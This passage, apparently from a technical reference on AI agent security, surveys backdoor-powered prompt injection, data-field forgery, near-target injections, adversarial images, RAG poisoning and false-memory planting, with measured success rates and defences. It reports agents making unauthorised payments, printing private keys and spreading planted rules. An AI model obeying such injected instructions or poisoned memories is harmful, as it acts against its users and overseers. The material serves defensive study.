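An attacker can also plant a backdoor whose only function is to make later injections work. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, fine-tuned three open models on 100,000 examples and poisoned 2% of them. Each poisoned example contained a second, harmless instruction between two copies of a trigger, and the model learned to answer that one instead of the user's. In the notation of the first section, with t for the trigger, the later attack is

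a′ = A(θ(P); s, u, h, c ⊕ t ⊕ i ⊕ t).

The attacker doesn't have to choose the instruction i until long after training, whereas the SilentCall agents could only ever perform the one upload.

The team then trained the models further, as a careful developer would, with StruQ or SecAlign, which teach a model to prioritise the user's instruction over any instruction in the data. The table shows how often the models followed an instruction to output a phishing address. For ordinary injections, it gives the rate for the most successful of five kinds.

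| Model | Defence | Ordinary injection | Injection with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | StruQ | 25.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 7.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 0.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama3-8B | StruQ | 39.4% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | SecAlign | 0.0% | 98.2% |

A developer who tested SecAlign only on ordinary injections would have concluded that it had solved the problem. The defence probably failed because its training examples never contained the trigger, so nothing in them contradicted the exception that the poisoning had planted.

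Poisoning defences did little better. The poisoned examples repeated the user's instruction at the end, which gave them a lower average perplexity than clean examples, so a perplexity filter would have removed clean data first. Chen and colleagues tried to repair the models by mixing in weights from the clean original and fine-tuning on clean data. On Llama3 this stopped the phishing attack completely, but a similar attack that requested an advertisement still worked 50.2% of the time, and more than 90% of the time on Qwen2 and Mistral.

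The result depends on the amount of poison, though. At 0.5% poison, the attack on Qwen2 was about as strong as at 2%. At 0.1%, or 100 examples, it succeeded about 70% of the time without a defence and about 7% of the time after StruQ. Data filtering can therefore help even if it misses some of the poison, as long as too little remains for the backdoor to survive the later training. All three models are small, and nobody knows where this threshold lies for a commercial model.

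### Agent Security Bench

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few studies that run different classes of attack on the same agents. It uses ten simulated agents, in fields such as finance and system administration, running on 13 language models. The attacker adds a harmful tool to the agent's toolkit, and an attack succeeds if the agent uses it. The benchmark includes direct and indirect injection, a planted backdoor, and memory poisoning, in which harmful plans sit in the agent's stored records.

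| Attack | Average success | Best result from a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 72.7% | Rewriting the request cut success from 78.4% to 44.5% |
| Indirect injection | 27.6% | Marking off the user's request with delimiters cut success from 28.0% to 25.0% |
| Memory poisoning | 7.9% | A language model that checked stored plans missed 66% of the poisoned ones and flagged 20% of the clean ones |
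| Planted backdoor | 42.1% | Paraphrasing the request cut success from 42.1% to 29.1% |
| Both injections plus memory poisoning | 84.3% | None tested |

The injection success rates in the middle column are averages across five phrasings, but the defence tests used one phrasing, so they start from slightly different figures.

These results show less about transfer between attack classes than the study's design suggests, because most defences were tested only against the attack they were meant for. Delimiters and a warning to ignore other commands were tested against both kinds of injection and barely affected either. Only paraphrasing was tested against both an injection and the backdoor. It lowered the success rate of direct injection by 21.5 percentage points and that of the backdoor by 13.1, but on GPT-4o it raised the success rate of direct injection from 55.5% to 62.5%.

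Also, the backdoor is in the system prompt, not the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues put sample plans in the prompt that showed the agent using the harmful tool whenever a certain phrase appeared, then added the phrase to the user's request. A clean system prompt would remove this backdoor, and a scan of the weights would find nothing. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a runtime defence stops a backdoor in the weights, or whether a poisoning defence stops an injection.

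All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and many were poor agents. On average they completed 29.5% of tasks without an attack, and Mixtral completed none, so a low attack success rate may only mean that a model couldn't use its tools. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against more capable models, except that the strongest models began to refuse. Under direct injection, Llama3-8B used the harmful tool 25.2% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 98.4% and GPT-4o 60.4%. This fits the argument about clean data, since the attack relies on the same skill that a model needs for its assigned tasks.

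### Diagnosing a wrong payment

The bookkeeper finds that the invoice assistant paid 9,000 euros without asking. The supplier's name is on the approved list, but the account number isn't the supplier's. The amount paid matches the scan, so the assistant did not misread it. The cause could be an instruction in the email, a false note in the assistant's memory or a backdoor in the model.

The company should first disable the payment tool and save the full context of the run, the stored memory and the exact version of the model. Restarting the assistant would wipe the context, and with it the best evidence. The investigator can then work through some tests, with payments simulated:

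1. **Replay the saved context** perhaps 20 times, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the assistant pays in 16 of the 20, a change that brings this down to zero is informative. If it pays once, the other tests will need far more runs.
2. **Empty the memory** and replay the step. If the payments stop, look for a stored note such as a standing approval for this supplier.
3. **Delete any text in the email that gives an order or claims approval.** If the payments stop, an injection is likely. If they continue with no such text anywhere in the context, suspicion falls on the model.
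4. **Copy any odd phrase into a plain invoice** that contains no instruction. An injection can't work without its instruction, but a trigger can. If the assistant pays this invoice too, the model probably has a backdoor. Changing the system date tests for a trigger like SilentCall's.
5. **Put a harmless instruction beside the phrase**, such as a request to reply in capitals. An assistant that obeys only when the phrase is present has the kind of backdoor that Chen and colleagues planted.

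If an unrelated model gets the same email and refuses to pay, that doesn't prove the first model has a backdoor. Jain and colleagues showed in replay experiments that injections often fail on a model they weren't written for. The better comparison is with an earlier version of the first model, from before the suspect fine-tuning.

| Cause | Evidence that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Injection in the email | Payments stop without the order or false approval | Clear the context and remove the email from the mailbox |
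| Poisoned memory | Wrong payments continue in new sessions after the email is gone, and stop when the memory is empty | Purge the entry and everything the assistant derived from it |
| Backdoor in the weights | The phrase or date works with no instruction present, and an earlier version of the model ignores it | Replace the model |
| Backdoor combined with injection | The assistant obeys instructions only beside the phrase | Replace the model and clear the context |

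In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by the access they require. An outsider can attempt indirect injection without direct access to the agent. They assign model and memory poisoning to attackers with access to the agent's internals, and consider these attacks less practical.

A repair aimed at the wrong cause can appear to work for a while. If a false note is in memory, clearing the context stops the payments only until the assistant next retrieves the note. Searching the memory for suspicious entries is also risky, because the checker in Agent Security Bench missed two-thirds of the poisoned ones. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the email arrived is safer, but loses some legitimate notes.

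Blocking a backdoor's trigger phrase may not be enough to stop it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also set off the backdoors it tested. Disabling the part of the model that recognises the phrase may not be enough either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that switch a model's output language and found that the internal features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

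Replacing the model means restoring weights saved before training on the contractor's data, or having the vendor trace the bad records, remove them and retrain. A company that reaches the model only through the vendor's interface can't scan the weights itself, so it depends on the vendor to do so. A company that downloaded the model from a third party should also compare the file's hash with the original publisher's, because anyone who repackages a model can add a backdoor.

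## What do defences built for instruction-level attacks cover?

Even with clean weights, the invoice assistant has to read email from strangers. To protect it while it works, a developer can mark outside text, train the model to ignore instructions in that text, scan for attacks, or limit what the agent can do if an attack succeeds.

### Marking text and ranking its sources

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, and the prompt includes instructions for how the model should treat each. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last in the input. Both are easy to add because the developer edits only the prompt. But, like role labels, the markers work only to the extent that the model acts on them.

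Other defences change that training. The instruction hierarchy, a scheme from OpenAI researchers, ranks system instructions above the user's, and the user's above any found in outside content. Its training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the correct answer follows the higher one.

StruQ puts the instruction and the data in separate slots. Software joins the slots with reserved separators and deletes any copies of those separators from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples that have a second instruction in the data slot and a correct answer to the first instruction only.

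SecAlign uses two answers to each attacked input x, one that follows the user (y_u) and one that follows the attacker (y_a). Training increases

log [π(y_u | x) / π₀(y_u | x)] − log [π(y_a | x) / π₀(y_a | x)],

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the undefended model. The expression starts at 0 and grows as the model moves from the attacker's answer towards the user's.

### Detectors and rare attacks

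A detector is a separate classifier, usually much smaller than the agent's model, that labels incoming text as safe or hostile. Developers train it on ordinary prompts mixed with known attacks. Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one document in 10,000 is hostile. A million documents then include 100 hostile ones, of which it catches 99. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

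99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%.

If the invoice assistant reads 200 emails a day, the bookkeeper gets about two false alarms a day and one hostile email every 50 days. The bookkeeper will probably stop reading the warnings long before then. If the software blocks flagged emails, the company loses about two genuine emails a day.

Catching every attack instead of 99% would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about half. The share would also rise to about half if attacks increased to one document in 100, so the same detector is more useful to a company under heavy attack. A second check on flagged items also helps if the two checks make different mistakes, as in the two-stage check on SilentCall's tool calls.

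A 99% detection rate is also optimistic for unfamiliar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available detector, on 935 standard injections from AgentDojo. It caught 326 of them (34.9%).

Some detectors rely on a secret instead of a list of known attacks. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON instead runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, the incoming text probably caused them rather than the user's request.

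### The October 2025 re-test

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences. The papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose an attack method likely to work against each defence and let the attacker revise its text after seeing the results. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows the automated attacks on defences against injection.

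| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training with separate slots | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training on pairs of answers | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with another request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

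Spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta-SecAlign 2%. The successful attacks often looked harmless. Many presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, so emphasising the user's task didn't help. Most of the attacks that succeeded against the trained models imitated system instructions, which fits the evidence on role confusion.

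People did better than the automated search. Over 500 participants in a competition produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone. On a subset of scenarios that both faced, the search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They allowed large amounts of computation, and their search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score. An outsider who sends one email has neither advantage, although they could get some of the feedback by practising on a copy of the agent. The team did not test any system designed to limit a hijacked agent's permissions.

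They argue that training helps only if the developer optimises new attacks against the model as it learns, as SecPO and PIPETTE later did.

### How well current models resist

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. Gray Swan also tested the model on 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

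Gray Swan has since started a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report some of its results, which appear below with results from the developers' own publications.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
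| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Anthropic and OpenAI reported different results for it, although both used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts. The sets of attacks or the versions of the model may have differed. A gap of a few percentage points between results from different publications therefore means little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is too large to explain this way.

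The software around a model can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own product, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the same protection.

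However, in a Gray Swan competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and compromised every model at least once (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

A long run of failed attacks is only limited evidence that an agent is secure. Willison (2026) discusses an agent running on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to hijack it. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each one's chance of success could be as high as 3/6,000, or 0.05%, at 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to attackers like those who tried. Willison credits the developers' training with making attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

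### Limiting what a misled agent can do

Privilege control checks each tool call against rules enforced by ordinary software. For the invoice assistant, the rules could require that the payee is on the approved list, that the account number matches the one on file, and that the bookkeeper has confirmed any amount above 5,000 euros. The software blocks any call that breaks a rule, whatever led the model to make it. Someone has to write and maintain these rules for every tool, and Choi and colleagues know of no practical way to generate detailed ones automatically with high accuracy.

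System designers can also control when an agent reads untrusted text, or which model reads it. In *plan-then-execute*, one of the design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected in 2025, the agent commits to a list of actions before it opens any email. The *dual-LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between a model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text and a quarantined model that reads it but has no tools.

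CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines these ideas with *information-flow tracking*, in which software labels every piece of data with its source. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the week's invoices. One email contains a request to send the supplier list to an outside auditor, and another contains a new account number for an approved supplier.

1. The planning model reads the system prompt and the bookkeeper's request. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, extracts a payee, an account number and an amount from each invoice, and makes the payments.
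2. The software runs the search and stores the emails with a label that marks them as outside data. The planning model doesn't see their contents.
3. The quarantined model reads each email and fills in the three fields. The request for the supplier list may affect what it writes there, but no line of the program sends that list to anyone.
4. The extracted values keep the outside label. Before each payment, the software compares the labels with its policy, which requires account numbers to come from the company's own records. The new account number came from an email, so the software blocks the payment or asks the bookkeeper.

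Without the check in step 4, the money would go to the attacker even though the program ran as planned. *SPA* (2026), a paper on a similar design, calls this a data-flow attack and notes that it needs no malicious instruction.

Data can also affect an action without becoming part of it. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay a supplier today if the email says the invoice is overdue, and otherwise on Monday. The account number and amount may come from trusted records, but the email still determines when the payment happens. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks these *implicit flows*, so it treats an action that depends on an outside email as influenced by outside data.

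That protection makes the agent much less useful. In tests by Choi and colleagues, an agent using CaMeL in strict mode completed 35 of 96 ordinary AgentDojo tasks (36.5%), while an agent without CaMeL completed 83 (86.5%). The researchers had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user, which may account for some of the loss.

### Forged data without an instruction

Choi and colleagues built an attack called *agent data injection*, which does not change the user's goal or the agent's instructions. A mailbox tool returns each email as a record with fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender field, but an outsider who sends an email writes its body. The outsider makes part of the body look like another record, so the model reads one email as two, and the second seems to come from someone the company trusts.

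An outsider could use this to give the invoice assistant a new account number in an email that appears to come from an approved supplier. The email contains no instructions. When the bookkeeper asks for the payment, the assistant sends it to the wrong account.

To put this in the notation of the first section, split the retrieved content c into m, the fields that the tool fills in, and b, the text that an outsider can write. A successful instruction injection makes the agent act as if the instruction i were in the user's request:

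A(θ; s, u, h, (m, b ⊕ i)) ≈ A(θ; s, u ⊕ i, h, (m, b)).

Data injection makes it act as if the forged data d were in the trusted fields:

A(θ; s, u, h, (m, b ⊕ d)) ≈ A(θ; s, u, h, (m ⊕ d, b)).

A conventional database recognises only exact separators, so a developer can neutralise any in a visitor's text. Language models also respond to inexact ones. In tests on six models, attacks using forged fields in JSON, a common data format, succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases. Stripping out every character that might pass for a separator reduced the success rate to 3% or less. But it also removed characters that web addresses and file paths need, so the models' accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 67–73%.

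The attack also worked on three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They accepted a comment with a forged author and ran the attacker's command. They also merged harmful code after reading a forged record of a review that never happened. All three ask the user before running a command, but the explanation they display repeats the model's mistake, so Choi and colleagues expect users to approve.

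The team then ran 108 data injections on AgentDojo against an agent running on GPT-5.2.

| Added defence | Type | Success of data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Detector for incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Detector for actions that don't fit the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Random codes on field names | Makes trusted fields hard to forge | 28.7% |
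| CaMeL without policies | Dual-LLM | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Information-flow tracking | 23.1% |
| Progent | Privilege control | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Tracking that includes implicit flows | 0% |

AgentDojo's standard instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without an added defence. Comparing this rate with the data injections' exaggerates the difference between the two types of attack, because the standard injections are old and fixed, while the team had just designed the data injections. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence's record against old attacks predicts little about how it will perform against new ones.

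The detectors failed because they were built to catch malicious instructions, and these attacks used forged data instead. Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck referred 14 to a human reviewer but identified the forged data as the cause only once, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked. CaMeL's normal mode did worse than its design should allow, because the code dropped the label marking data as coming from outside whenever the quarantined model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported this as a bug.

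Random codes and Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks, with agents completing 83.3% and 81.4% of them respectively. Most attacks that succeeded despite the random codes inserted a false entry into a list, such as an extra transaction in a history the agent was adding up.

### Injections that stay close to the task

An attacker can also keep the injected instruction but make it resemble the user's task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a public announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, based on some planning notes. An attacker could plant an instruction in the notes to abandon the announcement and print a fixed word, as many benchmarks do. The attacker could instead ask for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m.

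Gong and colleagues call the second kind *near-target* injection. They start from a correct answer y_ref and look for attack targets in the set

{ y : d(y, y_ref) ≤ ε and y is incorrect or harmful },

where d measures how much two answers differ. The bound ε plays a similar role to the one in an adversarial example, but it limits the change to the output instead of the input.

The tests covered seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and on two agent benchmarks, with three attempts per case. Near-target attacks succeeded more often than the fixed-target baseline on every model. On the language tasks, the increase was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for incorrect answers and 1.7 to 17.3 for harmful ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B followed the fixed-target attacks in 3.2% of cases, but near-target attacks made it give incorrect answers in 36.7% and harmful ones in 18.4%.

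The team did not adapt the attacks to each model, so a determined attacker might do better. But the program that wrote the attacks was given the user's request and a correct answer, which an outsider would have to guess. Guessing would be easy with the invoice assistant, because a supplier who sends an invoice knows what the bookkeeper will ask for. Each target also came with its own instruction, so better-fitting wording may explain part of the increase.

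A check on whether an action fits the user's request will probably miss many of these attacks. For example, a payment to the right supplier on the wrong date still looks like the payment the bookkeeper asked for.

### What carries over to altered scans and planted triggers

Marking text by its source does little against the altered invoice scan from the first section, which shows 480 euros but which the model reads as 4,800. The model can still misread the scan when it is marked as coming from outside. The assistant can't ignore the amount either, because it needs that figure from the invoice.

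Training a model to ignore orders in data doesn't help either, because the scan contains no order. A detector trained on known injections is unlikely to flag an invoice for a plausible amount. SilentCall's date trigger would get past the same three defences, since it is neither an order nor outside text. A developer could train other classifiers to find altered images or suspicious tool calls, but each would need its own training examples and produce its own false alarms.

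System designs carry over better, although information-flow tracking depends on the planning model being uncompromised. If the reference phrase that triggers the invoice backdoor is in an email, only CaMeL's quarantined model reads it. That model can't make payments, but it could still return a false amount. A trigger in the system prompt reaches the planning model, which could then add a line to its program that uploads the user's credentials to an attacker's address. That address would come from the program, not from an email, so a policy that trusts whatever the planning model writes would allow the upload.

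Fixed limits on permissions apply wherever a value came from. An agent that can't connect to outside addresses can't upload credentials to them, whether an injection, a misread image or a backdoor prompted the attempt. If software caps each payment at 5,000 euros and allows at most ten payments a week, the weekly loss can't exceed 50,000 euros.

But the altered scan costs the company 4,320 euros without breaking any of these rules. The supplier is on the approved list, the account number is correct, and 4,800 euros is below the limit. To stop this payment, the software needs to check the amount against a second source, such as the original purchase order. If it accepts only amounts within 5% of the order, a misread invoice for 480 euros can cost the company at most 24 euros extra.

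## Which attacks cross the lines between the three?

Each invoice example so far fits one class, but many published attacks combine features of more than one. An attacker can use a search program to find a string that a model will treat as an instruction, or leave an instruction in a file that an agent will read a month later. Researchers often call the second attack "poisoning", although it doesn't change the model's weights.

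### Two tests

Two tests help to sort these cases. Both are this reference's own, and neither is an established standard.

The *rewording test* checks whether an attack still works after the attacker's material is rewritten without changing its meaning. An instruction-level attack should still work because the model acts on the text's meaning, while an adversarial example should fail because it depends on exact pixels or characters.

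In the *fresh-session test*, the tester starts a new session with an empty memory, without the attacker's message, and checks whether the agent still misbehaves. Misbehavior caused by an injection or an altered scan should stop, while a backdoor in the weights should still cause it as long as the tester includes the suspected trigger.

For the invoice assistant, the emailed false approval still works after rewording but not in a new session, and the altered scan works in neither case. The planted reference phrase still works in a new session but probably not after rewording. Other backdoors would work in both cases, because a trigger can be a topic, which stays the same however someone words it.

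Testing an attack by rewording it also gives a success rate rather than a yes or no. The role-imitating attack of Ye and colleagues mostly failed once they removed the imitated style, even though its argument stayed the same. An instruction-level attack can therefore do almost as badly on this test as a gibberish suffix.

It can also be hard to tell whether a rewording keeps the meaning. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes tests on 500 README files, the setup guides that come with software. Planted instructions worked about 84% of the time as direct commands and less often as suggestions. The same action can be worded as either, but a command is more forceful. A tester should therefore try many rewordings, including some that keep the tone, and compare them with a run without the attack.

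### Learned strings that act as orders

Zou, Wang and colleagues published the best-known optimised suffixes in 2023. Their search program changes only the suffix. The instruction is the plainly worded request before it, so gibberish filters act on the suffix and refusal training acts on the request. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) lists this attack as "input-layer poisoning", although the attack changes no stored data.

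Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso applied the same kind of search to prompt injection in *Neural Exec* (2024). They looked for an *execution trigger*, a pair of strings t₁ and t₂ that an attacker can put around any instruction i to make the model carry it out. In the notation of the first section, the attacker's problem is roughly to

maximise over t₁ and t₂: the average over i of log P(the model carries out i | θ; s, u, h, c ⊕ t₁ ⊕ i ⊕ t₂).

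Averaging over many instructions makes the trigger reusable. The learned triggers worked much better than hand-written phrases with the same purpose and often looked nothing like them, so a blocklist of known phrases misses them. The rewording test gives a mixed result because the instruction still works when reworded but the trigger doesn't. A defender needs injection defences against the instruction and can add a filter for strange text to catch the trigger.

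The attacked input has the same form as in the backdoor attack of Chen, Li and colleagues, where an instruction works only between two copies of a trigger. But their attacker used poisoned data to teach the model the trigger, whereas a learned trigger works on a model that hasn't been poisoned. If the invoice assistant obeys instructions only when they appear beside an odd phrase, that alone doesn't prove it has a backdoor. One way to tell is to try the phrase on a version of the model from before the suspect training, where a learned trigger will probably still have some effect and a backdoor trigger will have none.

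### Images that make an agent call a tool

The altered invoice makes the model misread an amount. An attacker can also choose the pixels so that the model writes a particular tool call. With a* for that call, the attacker's problem is to

maximise log P(a* | θ; s, u, h, c + δ), with δ small.

Fu, Wang and colleagues used adversarial images to make an open model misuse tools in *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (2023). The images looked much like the originals and made the model write the attacker's chosen tool call about 98% of the time. These included calls to delete calendar events and book hotels, and the conversation with the user continued normally.

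The attacker perturbs pixels, as in any adversarial example, but the model responds by taking an action that nobody requested. It is hard to say what the model treats as an instruction, because the image contains no words and the attacker searches directly for pixels that produce the desired output.

An image has no wording to change, so the closest equivalent to rewording is to photograph it again or re-encode the file, which keeps what a person would see. That breaks many pixel-level attacks, although an attacker can allow for such changes when searching for an attack that works. A legible note printed on an invoice would survive both a new photograph and different wording. It is an ordinary injection delivered as an image, and SecPO's training on text carried over to attacks of that kind.

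Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) described an image that makes the model write an instruction in its first reply. The reply stays in the history h, and the model follows the instruction on later turns. The attack is then ordinary text, so discarding the image no longer stops it.

A text-only detector cannot flag these images. Adversarial training or re-encoding can weaken the pixel changes, and permission limits can block the tool call. A CaMeL-style design also helps because the quarantined model that processes the image has no tools.

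### Poisoned databases

Many agents search a document collection before they answer, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software represents the question and each document as a list of numbers, picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds those documents to the context.

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted documents in such a collection. For the attack to work, the search must select a planted document for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time in a collection of millions. A planted document can state something false without containing any instructions, so a defence that looks for instructions may miss it.

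*Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) added a trigger. The search selects the planted document only when the user's question contains a chosen word or phrase, and an optimised string in the document then steers the model. To a user this looks like a backdoor, because answers are normal until the trigger appears, but the trigger acts on the search and the attack does not change the model's weights. *AgentPoison*, as summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, similarly optimises a trigger so that an agent retrieves malicious examples from its memory or knowledge base.

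A false statement still works after rewording only if the search still ranks it highly, and an optimised string mostly stops working. The fresh-session test can make a poisoned database look like a backdoor, because the database is separate from both the session and the memory, so the attack persists when both are cleared. To tell the two apart, the tester also has to swap in a clean copy of the database. Scanning the weights or retraining the model would not fix a poisoned database.

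### Planting a false memory

An agent with a memory can carry an attack from one session to the next. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this with two equations. If M is the memory and U is the user's request with any attached document, one session changes the memory to

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

where W is the part of the system that writes memories. In a later session the user makes a new request U′, and the model G replies

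y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)),

where R retrieves stored memories. The attacker controls only a document inside U. To succeed, the attack needs the system to store a false memory, retrieve it later and act on it.

The team prepared 700 pairs of a document and a false memory, such as one saying that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. To plant the memories, they used a reusable template that one language model wrote and revised while another criticised its failures. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, when a separate program manages the memory and the later request is related to the false memory. The last column is the product of the other three.

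| Model | Stored | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

The team's own combined figures are similar, ranging from 3.0% to 66.0%. Their headline range of 60% to 89% covers only memories that the system had already stored and retrieved. When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, the combined rate was at most 5%.

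Storage varied more than any other step, and it depended on the system around the model. GPT-5.5 stored 91.5% of the false memories when it had its own memory tool, about twice as many as the separate program did. The team also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so this shows that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

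A memory system may store a summary instead of the original text, which in effect applies the rewording test to the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues counted a success only if the stored version kept the attacker's meaning. The false memory therefore survives rewording, although the template that planted it may stop working if reworded. Emptying the memory ends the attack.

The team mostly used ordinary injection defences, applied when the system writes to memory. On Kimi-K2.6, an automatically refined warning in the prompt cut the storage rate for behaviour-changing memories to 6.2%, but an attacker who adapted to the warning raised it to 64.6%. A simpler warning combined with markers around outside text kept the rate at 3.0% against an adaptive attacker. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, the rate was still 56.4% with the same combination.

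### What happens after the text is in memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) began with harmful text already in the agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer and gave two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, ordinary tasks in it. The planted rules included one to add code that prints the user's private key, one to use an outdated package with known security flaws, and one to recommend a particular credit card. Each cell of the table covers ten trials.

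| Model | Agent | Prints the key | Installs the package | Recommends the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials, a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. Each rule was also in a different file, so the columns don't show which goal is easiest to plant. GPT-5.2 accepted the package rule without running the command, so its 0% doesn't indicate resistance. In one example, it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the workspace.

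The team then ran two attack sessions with a harmless session between them, and checked whether the planted rule was still in the files afterward. Opus 4.7 never recommended the credit card, but the rule remained in nine of ten runs, so someone who later opened the same workspace with a weaker model would still be exposed. In one reply Opus identified the rule as a probable injection, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. Both Codex models usually deleted the rule about the private key and wrote a security rule in its place.

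Haiku 4.5 printed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the first session leaving the harmful code in a project file, which made the agent less suspicious when it found the code later. Emptying the memory would not remove that code, so the attack might survive the fresh-session test with clean weights, though the team did not try this.

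They assumed the text was already in the files because their early attempts to make an agent write it there from outside had not succeeded easily. Attackers who optimise their text do better. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes how researchers used a copy of a personal agent to train a language model to write emails that plant a false memory without the agent mentioning it. Over 56 test cases, the full attack worked 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running on GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these tests, the email was already in the inbox and the agent was working in the background, where the user is less likely to notice the attack.

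MemGhost's emails have something in common with all three classes. They are produced by optimisation, as adversarial examples are, they contain instructions, and they have a lasting effect, as data poisoning does. Cruder requests to quietly save a note mostly failed, so this attack too works with some wordings but not others.

### Keeping track of where a memory came from

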